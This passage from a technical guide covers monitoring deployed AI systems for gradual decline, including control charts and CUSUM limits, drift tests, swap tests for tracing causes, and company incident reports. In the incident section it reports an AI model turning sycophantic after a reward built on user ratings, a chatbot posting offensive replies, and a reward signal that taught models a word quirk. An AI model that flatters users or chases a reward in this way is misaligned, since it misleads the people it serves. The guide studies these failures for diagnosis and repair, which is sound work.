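For harmless tasks, the developer can use a large frozen set to track progress and a small live set to check that the results still apply. *RMSWeb* runs all its models within the same period because live websites change, and the developer can do the same with the old and new versions of its agent. If both versions do worse than last month on the live tasks but not on the frozen ones, the websites or live tools have probably changed.

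## Setting alarm limits for slow changes

The results of the checks described so far vary a little from week to week even when nothing has changed. A developer has to decide in advance how large a drop should prompt an investigation. If the limit is too close to the normal level, staff will spend time investigating chance variation, and if it is too far away, a decline can continue for months.

Suppose a developer draws 200 items at random each week from a larger pool of anchor items and hides them in the work it sends to a labelling vendor. The vendor's annotators have steadily labelled 92% of them correctly. Then their accuracy starts to fall by half a percentage point a week.

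### The ordinary control chart

A control chart is a running plot of a quality measure, with limits that show when a change is too large to be chance. The limits are usually three standard errors from the baseline. With a baseline accuracy of 92% and a sample of 200, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/200), or 1.92 points, so the lower limit is 92 − 3 × 1.92, or about 86.2%. Expected accuracy falls from 86.5% in week 11 to 86.0% in week 12, when it crosses the limit.

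This chart is slow because it tests each week separately. By week 8 the annotators have been below the baseline for two months, but the week 8 alarm depends only on that week's result.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The cumulative-sum chart, often called CUSUM, adds up the evidence. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025). Each week the developer calculates

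S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + shortfall − k)

S(t) is the running total after week t, starting from zero. The shortfall is the baseline minus that week's accuracy, measured in standard errors, so it is negative when accuracy is above the baseline. The allowance, k, is a fixed amount that the developer subtracts every week. The alarm sounds when S(t) exceeds a limit, h.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains the purpose of the allowance, k, and the reset to zero. Without k, chance alone would make the total drift further from zero. Without the reset, a long run of good weeks would move the total away from the alarm limit, and a later decline would have to reverse that movement before it could trigger an alarm. The best k is half the size of the drop that the developer most wants to catch, so a k of 0.5 suits a lasting drop of one standard error.

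With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the expected path looks like this:

| Week | Expected accuracy | Shortfall | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 90.0% | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 89.5% | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 89.0% | 1.56 | 2.71 |
| 7 | 88.5% | 1.82 | 4.04 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 2.09 | 5.62 |

The total passes 5 in week 8, four weeks before the expected accuracy crosses the ordinary limit. The last week when the total was zero also gives a rough estimate of when the decline began.

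The cumulative-sum chart is not always faster. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of measurements before an alarm when a measure shifts suddenly and stays there. These figures are for charts that watch for changes in both directions:

| Size of shift, in standard errors | Ordinary chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
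| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The ordinary chart catches a large, sudden fall slightly sooner, such as when a vendor replaces half its staff. Both charts use the same data, so the developer can run them together with almost no extra work.

### How random variation changes the timing

The week 8 and week 12 results follow the expected path, without noise. Real results scatter around that path, and an unlucky week can set off an alarm early. If each week's random error is independent, the approximate chance that each chart has sounded is:

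| By the end of week | Ordinary chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 10% |
| 7 | 37% | 49% |
| 9 | 65% | 88% |
| 11 | 88% | 99% |

Half of all ordinary charts would raise an alarm by week 8, well before the expected accuracy crosses the limit. The cumulative-sum chart therefore typically raises an alarm about one week sooner, not four. Its more useful advantage is that it seldom takes very long, reaching an 88% chance of detection two weeks sooner than an ordinary chart.

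An inaccurate baseline can make a cumulative-sum chart give far more false alarms. By Bourazas's formula, a chart that detects only falls, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, gives a false alarm about once in 940 weeks. If the true accuracy is 92% but the developer has set the baseline at 93%, weekly results fall short of the baseline by about half a standard error on average. This cancels the allowance, k, and false alarms come about every 38 weeks. Ten stable weeks of 200 items give a baseline with a standard error of 0.6 points, so a developer should collect at least that much data before relying on the chart.

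The errors may not be independent either. If the same few annotators are tired for several weeks, low results will tend to come in a row. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between successive measurements cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 measurements to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each result from the previous one and chart the prediction errors.

### The cost of watching many measures

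A developer with several vendors, topics and types of harm may have 40 weekly measures. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, there will be about 21 false alarms a year (40 × 52 × 0.01), and about a third of weeks will have at least one. Staff who find nothing wrong twenty times may not look carefully the next time.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of measures. A 1% weekly rate for all 40 measures together allows 0.025% for each and produces about one false alarm every two years. But the limit for each measure moves from 2.3 to 3.5 standard errors below the baseline, so the expected accuracy in the example would cross it in week 14 instead of week 9.

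A second measurement is often a better way to reduce false alarms. When a measure crosses its 1% limit, the developer has annotators label 200 new anchor items and investigates only if the new result crosses a looser 5% limit. Each year, about one false alarm would remain, and the second measurements would require roughly 4,200 extra labels. If accuracy has fallen as far as the first limit, the second measurement will confirm it about three times in four. The items must be new because recalculating the score from the same labels would repeat the same chance error.

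Measures of severe harm should have limits closer to the baseline. Suppose five of the 40 measures concern answers that could kill someone. The developer could keep a 1% false-alarm rate for those five and set 0.05% for the other 35. It would then get about 2.6 false alarms a year on the severe harms and 0.9 on the rest. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for clinical risk models, compared cumulative-sum limits of four, six and eight standard deviations over 48 runs. It recommends no default and argues that the choice should depend on the clinical harm from delay and the work that a false alarm creates.

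### What defeats the charts

Many monitoring systems update their baseline automatically, which can hide a slow decline. Suppose the developer compares each week with the average of the previous eight. If accuracy falls by half a point a week, that average is always about 2.25 points, or 1.2 standard errors, above the current value. The expected accuracy never reaches the ordinary limit, even if it falls by 26 points in a year. A cumulative-sum chart would still catch this decline. But if accuracy fell by 0.2 points a week, or about 10 points a year, the shortfall would stay just below the chart's allowance and the expected total would stay at zero.

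Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored hosted models hourly, also used a moving baseline, the average of the last 100 comparisons. That suits detecting the sudden replacement of a model, but a gradual change could go unnoticed. They suggest exploring cumulative-sum charts as an alternative. For slow decay, the baseline should stay fixed until someone decides to change it and records the reason.

Even a fixed baseline fails if the decline began before the developer set it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models in long conversations got worse from the first turn, so there was no healthy period to measure.

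Alarm limits set on one system are also unreliable on another. The same study developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule detected only 6 of 18 declining conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), monitors of a small model in training detected deliberate faults within 60 steps but also raised false alarms on all three healthy runs. This happened even with limits of 12 to 20 standard deviations, because healthy runs differed from one another by more than the noise within a single run. A developer that sets its limits from one vendor's labels should therefore recalculate them for the next vendor.

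A control chart that tracks only the overall average can also miss a decline in one category. If 20 of the 200 items concern doses and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 60%, the overall chart shows a drop of only 1.6 standard errors, while a separate chart for doses would show 4.5. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar problem with hosts of open-weight models. One host was good at two kinds of task and very bad at a third. A system that pooled results across tasks sent 6.7% of queries to a host unfit for them, while one that judged each kind of task separately sent none.

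Separate charts, however, soon leave too few cases in each. Suppose only ten anchor items a week are severe harms, and annotators normally miss 5% of them. Three standard errors above that rate is about 26%, so three misses set off the alarm. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of three or more misses in a week is 1.2%. That is about nine times the false-alarm rate expected under the three-standard-error rule, which assumes a bell-shaped distribution that small counts do not follow. If the miss rate triples to 15%, the alarm still has only an 18% chance of sounding in any given week. A cumulative-sum chart for counts does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. By Bourazas's formula, a chart tuned to detect a rise from 5% to 15% keeps a running total, adding each week's misses and subtracting 0.92. The developer would have to set the chart's alarm limit by simulation. Increasing the number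 of severe-harm items each week would help more than any choice of chart.

Outdated anchor labels can look exactly like annotator drift, and no control chart can distinguish the two. If one in every 200 answers in the anchor pool goes out of date each week, measured accuracy falls by about half a point, as in the example, even though the annotators are as good as ever. Before anyone retrains the annotators, a clinician should check whether the reference labels are still right for the items the annotators have started getting "wrong."

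### Tests on whole distributions

Other methods test whether this week's data as a whole differ from a reference sample. The permutation test used earlier for hosted models is one of them. These tests don't need correct answers, so a developer can run them on users' questions or a classifier's scores. But they react to any difference, including a harmless change in what people ask. They add nothing to a chart of overall anchor accuracy, where each result is either right or wrong.

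Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran several of these tests for 30 simulated days on census records, first with no change and then with a gradual shift in people's ages. One was the population stability index, which sorts values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the shares of new and reference data in bin *i*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy compares similarity within and between the samples, and the last method trains a classifier to tell them apart.

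| Test | False-alarm days out of 30, 50 records a day | False-alarm days out of 30, 200 records a day | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30 | 1.6 | Not given |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% of days |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0 | Near zero |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 46% of days |

The stability index fails on small batches because chance alone produces an average index of about 9/*n*, where *n* is the batch size, given ten bins and a large reference sample. At 50 records that average is 0.18, just below the customary alarm limit of 0.2, which Singh used on 14 columns of data. The average falls to 0.045 at 200 records.

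The other false-alarm counts are harder to trust. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, even on a single column, and these tests gave far fewer. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it.

### Detectors on language-model systems

Li's experiments with grading models are the closest published test to the anchor example. A grader repeatedly scored 200 items with fixed human labels, one for every five ordinary items, and Li replaced it partway through with a slightly more lenient version. The paired figures are for two datasets, of assistant answers and of summaries:

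| Method | False alarms with no change | Change detected | Median delay, in ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated 5% test on recent scores | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |
| Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 555 / 550 |
| Betting method | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 498 / 555 |

The repeated test seems to detect changes quickly only because it raises alarms so often. It is run after every new score, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. On the first dataset, 16 of 60 runs raised an alarm before the change had happened.

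The betting method starts with one imaginary unit of money and, at each anchor score, bets part of it that the grader has moved away from the human labels. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units. Li ran ten such bets on the first dataset, one in each direction for each of five scoring criteria, which limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10% however long the monitoring lasts. Page–Hinkley did much better when the new grader was clearly harsher, detecting the change in 65% and 100% of runs. Its poor result here therefore reflects the small change in scores, which rose by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

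*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to sound an alarm only when the average error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. At each step it used one human label and 15 labels from another model, and it used the human labels to correct that model's bias. In a question-answering test, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when using human labels alone. False alarms stayed below the 15% target. However, the monitor averages errors since monitoring began, so a long period with few errors delays the alarm. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the error rate jumps by 10 points after a year with no rise, the average will take another year to pass the limit.

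Checking too rarely can do more harm than choosing the wrong detector. In simulations by He and colleagues, a host's quality could drop just after a scheduled test. With tests every 100 queries, 3.7% of queries went to a host below the required standard. The share rose to 14.3% with tests every 400 queries and 38.6% with tests every 1,600. Continuous monitoring of the answers kept the share below 1%. In a live trial, though, their system wrongly suspended hosts after very few results.

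Published detection delays can look shorter than they are. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports that a cumulative-sum detector took an average of 11–13 tokens to detect that a model had started making things up, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same false-alarm rate. These averages include only the cases each detector caught. *KAISEN* warns that a stricter limit may miss the hardest cases altogether, which leaves them out of the average delay. A developer choosing between detectors should therefore compare the share of declines each one catches within a fixed time, such as eight weeks, and count every miss as a failure.

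## Tracing a change in behaviour to the input that caused it

After an alarm or a user's complaint, a developer knows that something has changed but rarely knows which input caused it. The table lists what an operator might see first, the inputs that could cause it, and the quickest test to tell those inputs apart.

| Sign | Possible causes | Quickest test |
|---|---|---|
| More refusals | Provider's model or filter, stricter labels behind the safety classifier, searches that return nothing useful | Check the logs for the component that refused, then resend the requests without the developer's own classifier |
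| More missed harms | More lenient labels behind the classifier, a changed model, new kinds of question | Run the old and new classifiers on the same stored answers |
| Confident outdated answers | An old document, a new edition that the search misses, the model's own old knowledge | Ask again with retrieval off, then with the current document pasted into the prompt |
| Broken formats | Hosted model, a changed tool, an edited system prompt | Give the model a stored tool reply that used to work |
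| A moved safety score | Scoring tool, answer key, test labels, or a real change in the assistant | Rescore old answers with the current tool and key |

A change in behaviour can have several causes, possibly at the same time. An assistant may refuse more often because annotators have become stricter, because the provider has tightened a filter, or because the search now returns blank pages and the assistant is right not to answer. If the filter is the cause, a developer that retrains its classifier will pay for new labels without stopping the refusals.

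### The swap test

In a swap test, the developer reruns stored requests with one input restored to its earlier version and everything else unchanged. If the old behaviour comes back, that input contributed to the change. The developer can run this test only if they have kept the earlier versions, the requests and the full answers.

Suppose the invented assistant's measured harm rate rises from 2% in June to 4% in September, with 2,000 requests tested each month. That is 80 flagged answers instead of 40, too large a difference to be chance. The developer puts June's requests through September's system and again gets 4%, so a change in users' questions is not the reason. A second run with nothing changed gives 3.9%, which indicates how much the rate varies by itself. The developer then makes one swap at a time:

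| Test | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| September's system, unchanged | 4.0% |
| June's stored answers, rescored with September's tool | 2.1% |
| September's system with June's safety classifier | 3.9% |
| September's system with June's corpus | 2.3% |
| September's system with June's model | 2.2% |

Rescoring should come first because it needs no new answers and costs only $10, at half a cent per answer. If September's tool had flagged 4% of June's answers, the change of tool could have accounted for the whole rise, and the next step would have been a bridging study of the two tools.

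Restoring the classifier tests the vendor's labels only indirectly, so clinicians also relabel 300 items from June's training batch and 300 from September's, mixed together with the dates removed. They reject about 5% of the vendor's labels from each month. That makes a large shift in the annotators' standard unlikely, though samples of this size could miss a small one.

By restoring an earlier version, a developer can find only the inputs that somebody changed. If a drug leaflet went out of date in July, its text is the same in both copies of the corpus, so the developer has to insert the current edition and rerun the questions about that drug.

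### When two changes act together

In the example, restoring the corpus lowers the harm rate by 1.7 points and restoring the model lowers it by 1.8. Together that makes 3.5 points, but the rate rose by only 2. A developer that stopped after the first successful swap would have blamed whichever input it happened to try first. A combined test runs all four combinations:

| | June's corpus | September's corpus |
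|---|---|---|
| June's model | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| September's model | 2.3% | 4.0% |

Suppose that over the summer a script imported superseded leaflets from a publisher's archive, and that the model was later replaced. Neither change would do much damage without the other, because the old model often gave the usual dose from its training instead of the one in the leaflets, while the new model follows retrieved passages more closely.

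The reverse pattern, in which either change alone would raise the rate to 4%, is harder to spot. Undoing one change at a time would leave the rate at 4%, so the developer would wrongly rule out both. Changes can also cancel each other out, as when a more lenient scoring tool hides a real rise in harm.

Testing every combination of the June and September versions of four inputs takes 16 runs. Ten are usually enough: the full June system, the full September system, the June system with each input updated in turn, and the September system with each input restored to its June version in turn. If an input's effect clearly differs between the June and September systems, it probably interacts with another input.

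This kind of interaction may have contributed when an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It gave no results for separate combinations of the changes.

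### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an investigation into why its Claude models gave worse answers in August and September 2025. The method of diagnosis is useful here, although the faults were in the software and hardware that run the models rather than in decaying labels or documents.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Effect | Repair |
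|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code triggered a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the report gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Rollbacks, beginning on 4 September |

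The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent more requests to the wrong type of server, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. If each message were routed independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, even at the 0.8% rate. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

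Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. The change had only amplified a fault that was already more than three weeks old. Reversing it would probably have reduced the complaints but left the original 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. The company gives several reasons, including that its tests were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A decline would be hard to detect anyway if it affected only a small share of requests. If misrouted requests failed 20 percentage points more often, the pass rate on a random sample of traffic would drop by only 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16%. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had few bad examples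 to work from.

The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the reports look like random decline. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), engineers had resolved two faults by 9 September, which had different dates and affected different models, and were still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September, after users' reports matched the symptoms of the compiler bug, they added Opus 3 to the list of models it affected.

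The compiler bug was the hardest to isolate, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPU chips but gave the correct result on an ordinary processor, which was in effect a swap test with the hardware as the input.

An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. Anthropic added it in December 2024 after finding that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely word. In August 2025 engineers fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper bug. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, so the bug's effect on that model remains unproven.

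### Comparable reports from other cases

A similar Anthropic report from April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces weeks of complaints to three product changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Two unrelated internal experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm it.

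The engineers found the effect of the instruction by ablation, a swap test in which they removed one line of the system prompt at a time. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no problem, but one test in a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop for both models they examined. xAI used the same method in July 2025, when its chatbot Grok posted offensive replies. An update had added obsolete instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI identified as responsible, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people.

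Some investigations find no main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding tool, Codex. The team moved all employees to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 optional settings, and reran evaluations across software versions, types of hardware and two months of prompt changes. It found a bug that made answers switch language in under 0.25% of sessions, and slightly worse results on some older hardware. More sessions had also become long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowered accuracy. The team concluded that several small problems and shifts in behaviour had combined.

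The case closest to a decayed input involves a reward signal. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that investigators first split the answers by personality setting. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were roughly 80 times as common there as in other responses. The investigators then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for outputs that contained those words.

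The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. Removing that setting from the prompt would not have removed the whole effect, because training had already changed the weights. Similarly, if a developer restores old labels but keeps the model it trained on the bad ones, the effect of the bad labels will not fully disappear.

All these accounts come from the companies responsible, and outsiders cannot fully check them. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code users cancelled their subscriptions and that at least one still doubted Anthropic's explanation after the company's April report. A customer that stores its requests and the answers can at least confirm when its results changed and whether they recovered.

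### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | A recent change is the likely cause and the old version still exists | Removes any improvements that came with the change |
| Relabel | Annotators applied the wrong standard to usable items | Takes expert time and does not repair models already trained |
| Retrain | A model has learned from bad labels or rewards | Slow, and the new model needs full testing |
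| Refresh | Documents or answer keys are out of date | Missed copies keep the error alive |
| Restrict use | Severe harm is possible and the cause is unclear | Users lose part of the service |
| Restart the measurement series | A score has changed meaning and rescoring is impossible | Breaks the comparison with earlier results |

The fastest repair is often temporary. OpenAI changed the sycophantic GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It dealt with the goblins by removing the reward and filtering the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the goblins.

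Switching to a different model is usually a poor emergency fix. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose companies had replaced a model in a working system in the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. Returning to an earlier version that the developer has already tested should be quicker, if the provider still offers it.

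In the example, restoring either the old corpus or the old model would lower the harm rate. Removing the superseded leaflets is better, because the provider will eventually retire June's model and a later one may follow the leaflets just as closely. Until the leaflets are removed, the developer can withhold answers about doses. Once they are gone, it should rerun the stored requests to check that the rate has fallen. It should also rerun the rest of its safety tests, because a repair can expose an older fault.

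### Reviewing past decisions

Repairing a bad input does not undo the decisions that the developer already made with it. To find those decisions, the developer first needs to know when the decline started. It usually started before the alarm, so the review should go back to the last check that gave a good result. Rechecking stored samples from the months between that check and the alarm can narrow the period.

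The developer then traces everything built on the input. Its inventory lists the decision that depends directly on each input, but other decisions may depend on it indirectly. For example, someone may have trained a classifier on a batch of lenient labels and used its scores to set a threshold that a later safety report cited. With provenance records, the developer can find the classifiers that used the batch.

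Suppose annotators became lenient over the summer, and the developer releases a classifier only if it misses fewer than 10% of harms. On the vendor's test labels, the miss rate was 5% in July, 8% in August and 9% in September. Clinicians relabel a sample and estimate that leniency lowered the measured miss rate by about three percentage points. With that correction, July's classifier would still have passed, but August's and September's probably would not. The estimate is good enough to decide which releases to re-examine first. Clinicians should relabel each month's test set before the final decision, because the error probably grew over the summer.

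The review should also cover releases that the developer rejected, since a stricter scoring tool may have blocked a safer model. The developer can search its retrieval logs for answers that drew on the superseded leaflets. If an answer gave a dangerous dose and the developer can still reach the person who asked, it should send a correction.
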